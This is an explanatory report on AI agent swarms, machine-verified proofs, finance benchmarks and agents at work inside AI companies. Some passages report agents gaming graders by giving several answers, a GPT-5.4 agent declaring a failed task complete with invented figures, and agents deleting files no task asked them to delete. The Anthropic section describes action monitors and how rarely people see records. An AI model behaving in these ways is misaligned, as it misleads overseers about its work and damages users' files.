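The October results somewhat support Noam Brown's view that the multi-agent method deserves less than 10% of the credit for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The table compares the two efforts, using Leech and colleagues' very rough estimates for the October tokens and cost.

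| | Navier–Stokes | Average October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 in the successful group | Usually one |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 1 to 20 million in all |
| Computing cost | Several million dollars | $100 to $1,000 |

The Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as an average October result. If each failed October attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The whole October release may therefore have cost about as much as one Navier–Stokes proof.

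This is not a fair test of swarms, because the problems differ in difficulty. The zeta function result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so the hardest problems may still need more than one agent and three hours. Giving a single agent the same budget of 130 billion tokens would be impractical, because writing them would take about a century at the successful group's average rate per agent. Understanding AI suggests Brown may mean that a single agent would have found the proof eventually, in which case the swarm's main benefit was speed.

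The October results also show that human working time can be a misleading measure of a task's length. Specialists had spent years on some of these problems, which makes them ultra long tasks by that measure, but the average result took a few hours. A model may succeed by finding a short route that people missed, which does not show that it could manage a project with months of unavoidable steps.

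### Accepting a proof that nobody fully understands

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have solved the first of two parts of the Millennium Prize Problem on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. This part is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI did not claim to have solved the second part, which is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles.

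OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished.

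If the physicists read the formal statement and its definitions correctly, this is a sound way to establish that the theorem is true. But a committee chosen by OpenAI is a weaker check than publication, because outsiders with other expertise or more doubts might notice something the five did not. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* complains that the announcement did not make clear exactly what OpenAI had proved. It also reports that the independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI on such releases called for the details immediately.

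Formalisation can take much longer than finding a proof. OpenAI dates the written Yang–Mills proof to 9 September and the finished Lean version to 16 October, a gap of five weeks, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. Even with a proof checker, it may therefore take weeks to confirm a swarm's proof.

### Reproducing a published experiment

A computer can repeat computational experiments, although no proof checker can verify them. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project at Salesforce that reproduced a published result in reinforcement learning. The original study found that training becomes unstable when a model learns from attempts by too old a version of itself, and that a mathematical correction prevents this. The agents had to show both effects in a small model and a large one.

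The system resembles an orchestrator-worker swarm, though it did most of its work in short sessions over the ten days, and the paper does not report how many agents worked at once. A main agent, called the driver, ran at intervals. Each time, it read a short summary of the project, made decisions, assigned work and wrote a new summary. It never read more than 40 lines of any log. Its context was cleared or condensed 47 times, and each time it resumed from its files.

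Cheaper workers carried out most tasks, and a more capable agent reviewed the results. Work that failed review went back with comments, and only a second failure moved it to a stronger model. A person looked in once a day. Over the ten days, the project used:

- 438 worker sessions, 35 of them with the stronger model
- about 40 experiments
- 2,215 hours of graphics-processor time, out of a permitted 3,000
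- 30 critical reviews, which found seven serious problems
- 25 requests for help or a decision from the person.

Before each experiment, the driver recorded a hypothesis, criteria for success and a rule for stopping early. A reviewer with no memory of the earlier conversation then looked for faults in the plan. It caught mistakes that could have produced convincing but false results. In one case, agents could have passed a test without solving the task. In another, a stopping rule would have compared the new method with the old one during a temporary dip in the old one's performance.

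The driver's direction also made a large difference to the work itself. Three workers had failed to explain why each training step of the large model took 958 seconds. The driver listed six possible causes, then gave one worker new instructions every half hour based on its latest measurements. The time per step fell to 180 seconds. Without such direction, long-running agents tend to settle on one general approach and make small changes to it, missing better ones.

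The project reproduced the original finding, but it is only one case, and Nijkamp and colleagues describe it as proof that the approach can work, not as a benchmark. The agents also knew what result to expect and redesigned one of the test environments four times, which can favour the expected result even when nobody intends it. The reviews reduce this risk, but another team would have to repeat the work to rule it out.

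Open-ended research has no published answer to aim for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, but they show that working experiments are not enough, because someone also has to judge whether the experiments answer the question and whether the conclusions follow.

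### Laboratory and observational science

In laboratory science, each check uses materials, equipment and time, so testing can quickly become the limiting factor. Suppose a swarm proposes 1,000 possible drugs in a day and a laboratory can test ten a week. Testing them all would take nearly two years. If 1% of the proposals work and the laboratory only has time to test 50 chosen at random, it will probably find none that work. If the swarm can rank its proposals well enough that 10% of the top 50 work, the laboratory should find about five by testing those instead.

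More agents would help here only if they improved the ranking, and the laboratory can't tell whether the ranking is good until it has tested some of the proposals. The agents can check the literature, calculate chemical properties and remove proposals that are obviously toxic. These checks are useful, but they can all rely on the same mistaken assumption about the disease.

The Salesforce project had a mild form of this difficulty. Each experiment took an average of about 55 hours of graphics-processor time, so the agents could not try everything. But they could stop an experiment halfway, change one number and start again from the same conditions. Biologists working with living cells or animals have much less control. Their experiments may fail because the hypothesis is wrong or because somebody stored a chemical at the wrong temperature.

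Observational scientists, such as astronomers and epidemiologists, often have plenty of data already. A swarm can divide the analysis and finish quickly, but it cannot rerun history with one cause removed. If people who take a certain medicine live longer, the reason may be that they are richer or were healthier from the start. A thousand agents analysing the same records could all miss a difference that nobody recorded. The best check is often to predict what future data will show and wait until they can be collected.

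Scientists still need observations even when a proof is perfect. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the singularity is a fact about the equations and has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine points out. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before OpenAI's proof because its predictions closely matched their measurements.

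### Open data, open code and preregistration

Scientists developed several practices to make one another's work easier to check. Open data lets others repeat an analysis and try different methods. Open code lets them find programming errors and steps missing from the published description. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis, method of analysis and criteria for success before they see the results, so others can tell if they later change any of these to fit the results.

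Preregistration is particularly useful with swarms because agents can try so many analyses. If a treatment has no effect and 1,000 agents each test a different outcome at the 5% threshold, about 50 will find an apparent effect. A paper that reports only the strongest of these results can mislead readers even if it includes all its data and code.

A swarm could also preregister a thousand hypotheses and publicise only the ones that succeed. Readers therefore need the full list so that they can apply a stricter threshold, such as 0.005% for each of 1,000 tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%. A simpler defence is to let the agents explore half the data while someone outside the swarm withholds the other half. The swarm then submits one hypothesis for a final test on the withheld data. As with held-out tests in software, this works properly only once.

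| Practice | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | Wrong calculations, conclusions that depend on one method | Faulty measurements, missing variables |
| Open code | Programming errors, undisclosed steps | A method that does not suit the question |
| Preregistration | Criteria changed after the results were known | A trivial or badly chosen hypothesis |
| List of all attempts | Selective reporting | Attempts missing from the list |
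| Repetition by another team | Chance findings, mistakes by the first team | Mistakes both teams make |

OpenAI followed some of these practices in October. It reported how many problems it had tried, which is essential for judging a success rate. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the computing used, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI's advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, and to publish results promptly. But OpenAI had not released the model, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment. Leech and colleagues say that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, while International Business Times reports that OpenAI published no prompts.

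These omissions matter less for a theorem than they would in most sciences, because if Lean accepts the proof and the statement is right, the theorem is true however many attempts the model made. They matter a great deal for claims about the model, such as how often it succeeds or how much help it had.

### Novelty, importance and credit

A proof checker cannot establish whether a result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers he had not known about. The solutions may all have been correct, and finding them was useful, but they were not new. SiliconANGLE mentions this episode in its report on ten later OpenAI results, which did come with Lean proofs.

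Importance is even harder to check, and experts can disagree about it for years. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, considers the existence proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. He thinks the unsolved second part could explain more about the particles inside atoms, and guesses that its proof is far off. A swarm could not have settled the question of importance by testing, because people have to decide what they want the theory to explain.

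OpenAI's swarms have mostly worked on famous open problems, which were already considered worth studying. AI may still help in choosing how to attack these problems, because it may not share experts' expectations. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people made little progress on one conjecture because they believed it was true.

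The most bitter dispute has been over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems with the help of several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about their work. Buckmaster announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

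According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have benefited from work the two had done with its products. OpenAI denies that anyone, including the agents, saw the work before it was public. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that their anonymised usage data helped improve its models. It acknowledges that their result for the Euler equations with an outside force came first, and points out that its own Euler result has no such force.

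Checking the proof could not resolve this. A complete record of the training data and everything the agents read would help, but companies rarely publish one, and an idea can influence a model without leaving an obvious trace. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI made outside groups responsible for crediting the people whose ideas its models had used in the results it announced later in October. The company says it will not seek academic credit itself. It had argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about.

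### The load on reviewers

If a specialist needed 40 hours to read each of the 722 manuscripts properly, reading them all would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. The 40-hour figure is invented and probably much too low for a difficult proof. Producing the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

Lean removes part of this work, but a certificate does not explain why a theorem is true. One of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximations given by known methods is out of practical reach. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody had yet understood it. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the manuscript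 unclear and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof he received in his own project the most horrendous he had ever read.

Mathematicians can use a theorem they do not understand, much as programmers use code they have never read. But they usually value a proof for methods they can apply to other problems, and they cannot learn these from a proof they cannot follow. Bloom wrote that people still had a vital role in discussing, digesting and improving an earlier OpenAI proof.

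OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results, and it asked specialists to write their own explanations of one of its late-October results. AI could also do some of the rewriting. A company could ask its agents to check each lemma in a paper against its Lean version before publication, which might have caught the Navier–Stokes discrepancy. Kevin Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. Unless they do more of the rest, people will come to understand new results much more slowly than computers verify them.

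## Expert-graded tests: mergers, acquisitions and financial analysis

A buyer considering a merger wants an opinion about a price, and no program can check that opinion the way Lean checks a proof. Researchers therefore ask bankers to write realistic tasks and set the standards for grading them. Each task takes a person between 15 minutes and 21 hours, while a whole deal usually takes several people weeks.

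### From a list of companies to a bid

A company that wants to buy another starts by screening possible targets. Its analysts, or those of an investment bank, collect figures on dozens or hundreds of companies and drop the ones that are too big, too expensive or a poor fit. If the owners of a promising target agree to talk, the buyer signs a confidentiality agreement and gets access to the data room, an online archive of the target's contracts, accounts, tax returns and legal letters.

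The analysts then normalise the accounts, which means adjusting them for anything that will not recur or would change under a new owner. For example, they take out the profit from selling a building, and if the founder draws almost no salary, they include the cost of a hired manager. They use the adjusted profit to estimate what the target is worth. They can base the estimate on the prices of similar companies, or use discounted cash flow, which means forecasting the cash the target will produce and counting later cash for less because the buyer has to wait for it.

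The merger model combines the two companies' accounts, adds the cost of paying for the deal and shows the effect on the buyer's profit. Meanwhile, lawyers, accountants and other specialists carry out due diligence, a systematic search for problems such as unpaid taxes, lawsuits or customers who may leave. Finally, somebody recommends either a price and conditions or walking away.

| Stage | Work that agents can do in parallel | Judgements the work depends on |
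|---|---|---|
| Screening | Collecting figures on each company | What the buyer is looking for |
| Data room | Reading and summarising each document | Which findings matter when put together |
| Normalising accounts | Searching for unusual items, matching figures to documents | Which items will not recur |
| Valuation | Applying several methods, finding similar companies | Growth, required return, which companies are really similar |
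| Merger model | Running scenarios once the model exists | Normal profit, price, financing, savings |
| Due diligence | Tax, legal, technical and commercial reviews | Whether a problem changes the price or ends the deal |
| Recommendation | Drafting, arguing the case against | Almost all of the above |

Reading documents is the work best suited to a swarm. If a data room holds 3,000 documents and a person needs ten minutes for each, reading them all takes 500 hours, which is an ultra long task by itself. But if each agent reads a separate set of documents, the swarm may fail to connect a customer's contract with the sales figures, as in the earlier example. Recording findings in a shared table with one row per customer could reduce this risk by putting the contract and the sales figures side by side.

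The financial stages are harder to divide because each uses the results of earlier ones. Agents can build the valuation and the merger model at the same time with provisional figures, but if the estimate of normal profit later changes, they must recalculate both and perhaps revise the recommendation.

### A $1.2 billion purchase

A buyer earns $500 million a year after tax and has 100 million shares, so its earnings per share are $5.00. It borrows $1.2 billion at 6% to buy a target that earns $80 million after tax. The interest is $72 million a year, or $54 million after tax at a 25% rate, because interest reduces the buyer's taxable profit. The buyer also expects combining the two businesses to save $40 million a year before tax, or $30 million after tax.

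| $ million a year, after tax | Buyer alone | With the target | With the target and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's profit | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Target's profit | | 80 | 80 |
| Interest | | −54 | −54 |
| Savings | | | 30 |
| Total profit | 500 | 526 | 556 |
| Earnings per share | $5.00 | $5.26 | $5.56 |

(A real model would also include advisers' fees, the cost of achieving the savings, repayment of the loan and several accounting adjustments.)

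Earnings per share rise even without the savings, but this is weak evidence that the price is right. They rise because the loan costs 4.5% after tax, while the target's profit is 6.7% of the price. The buyer could pay almost $1.78 billion before its earnings per share fell below $5.00. If it instead paid the same $1.2 billion for the same company with 16 million new shares worth $75 each, earnings per share would stay at $5.00.

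A simple discounted cash flow valuation addresses the price more directly. It treats the $80 million as cash that grows by 2% a year forever, and divides it by the required return minus the growth rate. At a required return of 9%, the target is worth $1.14 billion, a little less than the price. At 8%, it is worth $1.33 billion, so the same purchase looks cheap.

An error in the accounts would affect every result. If $12 million of the target's profit came from selling a building, its normal profit is $68 million. Earnings per share without savings then drop from $5.26 to $5.14, and the value at a 9% return falls to about $970 million. If losing a major customer removes 40% of the original $80 million profit, earnings per share without savings fall to $4.94, and the deal makes the buyer's shareholders worse off by this measure.

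### What a program can check

A program can repeat all of this arithmetic almost instantly. It can also test the links in the financial model by changing one input, such as the tax rate, and checking that every figure that depends on it changes too. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models on professional work, requires working links in its Excel Modeling Benchmark, where a single switch must move the entire workbook between, for example, an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. The tasks include merger models and data-room summaries, and an expert would need at least five hours to build each model.

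Sources are also fairly easy to check. A program can trace the $80 million to a page in the audited accounts and compare the two numbers. A match rules out a copying error but doesn't prove that the accounts are accurate.

The savings are much harder to check. Suppose $30 million comes from closing an office with 300 employees who cost $100,000 each, and $10 million from buying supplies together. A program can confirm the multiplication and count the employees in the payroll file, but it cannot confirm that customers will stay when the people they deal with leave, or that suppliers will agree to lower prices.

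### BankerToolBench

*BankerToolBench*, from April 2026, is the test closest to ordinary deal work. It has 100 tasks, 62 of them purely from mergers and acquisitions. Each task closely follows a job a banker had already done at work, and at least four bankers contributed to it. The agent receives a request like one a senior banker would send to a junior, along with documents, market data and company filings up to a fixed past date. It has to deliver finished spreadsheets, slides or reports. Bankers needed five hours per task on average.

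A grading agent checks each file against the rubric. It agreed with human bankers on 88% of the criteria, slightly more often than the bankers agreed with one another. It can inspect the formulas in a spreadsheet as well as the numbers they produce. This matters because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 typed most of the key values into their financial models instead of using formulas. In the deal above, an agent that typed in $5.56 would have the right answer, but if the interest rate then rose to 7%, the cell would still show $5.56 when the correct figure was $5.47.

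The best of the nine models was GPT-5.4.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Average score on the rubric | Slightly more than half |
| Tasks with work that needs light edits at most (estimated from the score) | 16% |
| Tasks where all three attempts reached that level | 13% |
| Tasks with every critical criterion met | 2% |
| Work that bankers would send to a superior unchanged | 0% |

Merger models were among the weakest categories, averaging 35% across all the AI models, although there were only six such tasks. GPT-5.4's agent made basic mistakes with cost savings. In one case, it added $75 million of savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses. This kind of mistake can leave profit correct, so checking only the final profit might miss it. In another case, savings were due to reach $40 million a year, with 75% of that in the first year. The agent should have shown $30 million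 before tax but showed only an after-tax figure. One agent's presentation gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201 billion on the next.

Some failures came from unwritten rules. Scores rose substantially when bankers added background knowledge and formatting instructions they would not normally give a colleague. When several experienced bankers reviewed the same work, they found very different faults, which is partly why the rubrics became so long.

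The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that more than half of the bankers would use the agents' work as a starting point, so work that nobody would send may still be useful. How much time it saves depends on how long the bankers need to find the mistakes. These results are for models from before the summer of 2026, and newer models do much better on another test.

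### APEX-Agents

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had bankers, consultants and lawyers act out invented projects for five to ten days to create realistic material. One expert played the client while the others exchanged emails and wrote the documents. The ten banking projects average 172 files each. The experts then wrote tasks that an agent can complete only by searching those files.

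The banking tasks are short, taking about 1.4 hours each by the experts' estimates. In the original version, only 17% required a file, and most of the others asked for an answer such as a single figure. One sample task in Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026) gives the agent a finished merger model. The agent has to change the assumptions about savings and the share price, then show how earnings per share vary with the price and the proportion of the payment made in cash. The rubric has eight criteria, one for each number in the answer, and each number must be correct to two decimal places.

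In July 2026, Mercor, the company behind the test, noticed that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". An agent unsure whether to use a mean or a median could report both results, and the old judge would give credit for the right one. The new judge gives no credit for such an answer. Experts also revised the tasks so that the right answer can always be determined from the files, and kept 80 tasks for each profession.

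The deciding information is often in an old email, so an agent has to look up how the firm usually does things, as a new analyst would. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate on the same tasks was about 30 percentage points higher. Many of its failures may therefore have come from not searching. A swarm could address this by assigning one agent to collect the firm's rules before the others start.

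### AutoSwarm's finance results

The investment-banking tasks on which AutoSwarm gained about six points are the banking part of APEX-Agents 1.1. Li and colleagues ran their swarm once on each of the 80 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna for every agent. Their comparison did not include the strongest models, so the table below adds three of them from Mercor's September ranking.

| System | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
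|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, single agent | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single agent | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, single agent | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| AutoSwarm with GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.0% | 41.3% |
| GLM-5.1, single agent | 46.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single agent | 40.9% | 35.3% |

(Mercor's page still mentions the old version's 160 tasks, but the harness it names is the one for version 1.1.)

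AutoSwarm completed 33 tasks, about five more than GPT-5.6 Luna would be expected to complete alone. Five tasks in a single run is a small difference, and the single agent's score comes from Mercor's own harness, so some of the gain may not come from teamwork. Using Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of GPT-5.6 Luna made about six times as much difference as adding the swarm. Nobody has published a result for AutoSwarm with a leading model on this test, so it isn't clear whether leading models would gain as much.

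The best banking score for completed tasks was 27.3% in January, when Vidgen and colleagues published the original results. The rise to 71.3% is impressive, but clearer tasks account for part of it. In an earlier ranking, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best banking score, meeting 55.7% of the criteria on average, but this was well below the best scores in law and consulting. The same model met 66.7% in the September ranking.

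These scores also do not measure performance on ultra long tasks. According to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026), each agent in the ranking had at most 100 turns and three hours. If a deal needed ten such tasks and an agent had an independent 71.3% chance of completing each one correctly, it would get all ten right about 3% of the time without review.

### Average scores and complete answers

The average score gives partial credit, so it is useful for comparing models and tracking progress. The share of tasks with every criterion met is a better guide to whether someone can rely on the result, but it depends heavily on the length of the rubric. An agent that meets each criterion 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 97% of tasks with three criteria but only 22% of tasks with 150. This explains part of the difference between the two banking tests. APEX-Agents originally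 had about three criteria per banking task, and its two measures in the table above are four to seven points apart. On *BankerToolBench*, GPT-5.4 met about half the criteria, but it met all the critical ones on only 2% of tasks.

One wrong input in a deal model can change every result that depends on it. If an analyst treats the $40 million of savings as an after-tax figure, earnings per share come out at $5.66 instead of $5.56. The target's estimated value to the buyer is then also too high, and the bid may be too. Nearly every formula in the workbook might still be correct, but a reviewer who knows that 95% of a model is right still has to check all of it to find the errors.

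Counting every criterion equally would penalise minor faults too heavily. One agent's presentation about Netflix lost marks for using Netflix's red instead of the bank's blue, which a banker can fix in a minute. *BankerToolBench* therefore separates critical criteria from minor ones. Even so, work that scores above 95% may not be fit for a client.

Agents complete even fewer tasks when they must succeed on every repeated attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 completed the most tasks on a single attempt, 68.6% across all three professions in APEX-Agents 1.1. Bennett and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, completing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

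### Other finance tests

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests core tasks of a financial analyst. According to *BankerToolBench*, questions in the original version took an expert 16 minutes on average. Agents already do this kind of work quickly and cheaply. In June, Vals AI ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first with 64.4%, averaging $0.80 and four and a half minutes per question. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.4%. Scores from different versions cannot be compared to measure how much the models improved. Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) also lists a test on long credit agreements, which matter to any buyer that borrows.

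Mercor tests accounting separately in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. In 61 of the tasks, the agent must compare two sources, find the differences and explain or correct them. Normalising a target's accounts involves much of the same work, and an agent can often check its result by confirming that the totals agree.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including financial analysts but not investment bankers. Its tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the best model has won or tied in about 74% of comparisons. This result is much more favourable than the bankers' in April, partly because work can match or beat a professional's and still need corrections before anyone uses it. Most GDPval tasks also come from outside finance.

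A newer model can do worse at professional work than its predecessor. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scale works like a chess rating, so Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's. Astra may have done less work, as it took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45. Astra did slightly better than Sol on a test of reasoning about professional documents, but it met every criterion in only 31% of attempts.

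Rankings also vary between similar tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash met an average of 67.4% of the criteria on the separate set of 100 tasks in Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* (2026), but it met every criterion only 11.9% of the time on the APEX-Agents banking tasks. The gap is probably too wide for the difference in measures alone to explain. A bank choosing a model would do better to test candidates on its own past deals, where the bank already knows which mistakes matter.

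### Use in banks

Large banks have given their employees access to AI, but their public statements are mostly about general tools. Evident's *Model dating game* quotes Marco Argenti, Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, saying that the bank's firm-wide assistant lets users choose among the latest models. Biswa Sengupta, who works on JPMorgan's equivalent, LLM Suite, thinks getting access to models is easy compared with building the software around them, which includes secure ways to run models from several companies side by side. A bank would need such software to run a swarm, but neither statement describes agents completing a deal analysis.

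*BankerToolBench* describes similar everyday use. Banks have introduced AI to draft text, summarise filings and look up financial data, and many bankers give it parts of a task while keeping control of the whole. Finance adopts automation quickly when it works. By the 2010s, high-speed and algorithmic trading made up about half of share trading in the United States. But a trading program gets a price within moments, so a firm soon notices when the program loses money.

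None of these tests or statements documents a swarm that took a real deal from the list of targets to the final recommendation. A firm may have done this without disclosing it, because deals are confidential and a buyer with a faster way to analyse targets would have good reasons not to tell its competitors.

The companies that run the benchmarks also have an interest in the results. Mercor and Handshake AI, which created BankerToolBench, both supply experts or expert-made data to AI developers, so they benefit if models still need bankers' knowledge. This is a reason to be more cautious about Mercor's general statements on what agents cannot do than about its measurements. It doesn't make either company's scores wrong, and both have released tasks that others can run.

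### Confidential data and missing documents

The target's documents may include customers' names, employees' salaries and details of unannounced products. The confidentiality agreement usually limits who may see them, so a buyer would have to check whether the agreement allows it to send them to an AI company. Mercor notes that business versions of most leading models offer an option that prevents the provider from retaining the data. A bank would still have to check the exact terms and its own rules.

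A swarm raises a further problem because its agents work by sharing information. If the buyer and the target are competitors, their lawyers often allow only a small separate team to see the target's prices, since the two companies must keep competing if the deal fails. A bank may also have different teams advising rival bidders. A single message board for all the agents would break these barriers. The harness would need to control which agents can read which files and messages, although this would make it harder to connect related facts.

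Agents can also damage the files they work with. In the original APEX-Agents experiment, 36 of 30,720 runs (about 0.1%) deleted files, although no task asked for this. Data rooms usually give outsiders read-only access, but the buyer's own working files may have no such protection.

A serious weakness of the tests is that they don't reproduce the problem of missing documents. In a real deal, the seller decides what goes into the data room and may leave out a damaging contract or upload it on the last day. Xu and colleagues use "work openness" to mean how much an agent has to discover for itself while working, and a real deal has a high degree of it. APEX-Agents instead guarantees that the files contain everything needed for the answer. Version 1.1 also penalises an agent for giving alternatives, which is fair when one answer is right but not when the honest answer is a range, as it may be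 in a deal.

When an agent running GPT-5.4 could not retrieve a company filing, it sent more than ten identical requests, ignored an error message that suggested listing the available files, and declared the task complete. About 13% of the failures that *BankerToolBench* identified in this model's runs involved invented figures, such as an offer price or an estimate of savings, which the agent presented as properly derived. A human analyst would be expected to ask the seller for the missing document, and the seller's reluctance to provide it might itself be an important finding.

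### Negotiation and responsibility

The seller also reacts to what the buyer does. If the buyer asks many questions about one lawsuit, the seller learns that the buyer is worried, and may offer a guarantee or prepare a defence. A lower bid might bring the price down or lose the deal to a rival. The customers in CEO-Bench's simulated company negotiate, but the finance tests give the agent a request and grade what it delivers. Even in APEX-Agents, the expert who played the client took part only while the team was creating the project's files.

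Somebody must also take responsibility for the advice. The buyer's directors approve the purchase and have legal duties to the company. Its bank may sign a fairness opinion, a formal letter stating that the price is financially fair to shareholders. Both can be sued if they were careless, whereas a swarm has no professional licence and no money to pay damages. The directors and bankers therefore need to understand the analysis well enough to defend it. If they have to trace every important figure and reconsider every assumption, their review could take up much of the time the agents saved.

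### Results that take years

Hewlett-Packard bought the British software company Autonomy in 2011 for about $11 billion. A year later it wrote off $8.8 billion, blaming more than half of the loss on misleading accounts. The dispute was still before the English courts in 2025. Even in ordinary acquisitions, a buyer often needs three to five years to see whether it made the savings it expected. By then it can be hard to separate the effect of the deal from changes in the economy or management.

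This delay makes it very hard to measure whether a swarm gives good advice. Suppose that 50% of deals succeed with human analysis and 60% with a swarm's, which would be a valuable improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need nearly 400 deals with each kind of analysis. A bank that advised on 20 deals a year with each kind would need almost 20 years to collect them, and the models would have changed many times by then.

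Banks could get faster feedback by testing parts of the analysis. They could take the data room from an old deal, remove anything written afterwards, and compare the risks agents find in it with the problems the buyer later discovered. This would work better with private documents than with famous deals, whose outcomes may be in the models' training data. Agents could also forecast the target's sales for the next quarter, which the buyer can check within months. Neither test covers deals the buyer rejected, since nobody can observe how those would have turned out.

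## Observation of agents at work inside companies

Records from companies show how often people have to help the agents and what happens to the work after the agents finish it, both of which most benchmarks leave out. AI developers publish some of these records about themselves. Economists and software researchers have obtained others from ordinary firms and from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

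### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. The count covers all kinds of research and engineering work, so it is not the size of a single swarm.

Anthropic published the figure in September along with a new measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where an AI notices a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from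 a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

The increase is large, but the percentage is less exact than it looks because Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal documents. A model that overrated other agents would raise the score. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. The percentage measures how people and agents share the work, and gives little indication of the quality of the results.

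People can read only a tiny part of what so many agents do. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Spending one second on each would take about 278,000 hours, a month's work for more than 1,700 people. An automatic monitor therefore checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. About 50 of those go to a person, so people see roughly one record in every one to two million by this route. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they do not replace a check on whether the research is correct. The blocking rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

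### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such tasks may approach the 40 hours of an ultra long task, but the definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help the system may get.

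OpenAI does give figures for shorter tasks. An AI classifier examined researchers' requests to agents, estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

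If a 40-hour project consists of eight five-hour pieces, and agents complete each piece without help half the time, the chance that nobody has to intervene in the whole project is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. This suggests that somebody would need to be available throughout a project of this length. It doesn't mean that the other 99.6% of projects would fail, because an intervention may be as small as answering a question. The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine, so its success rates apply mainly to work that is relatively easy to check.

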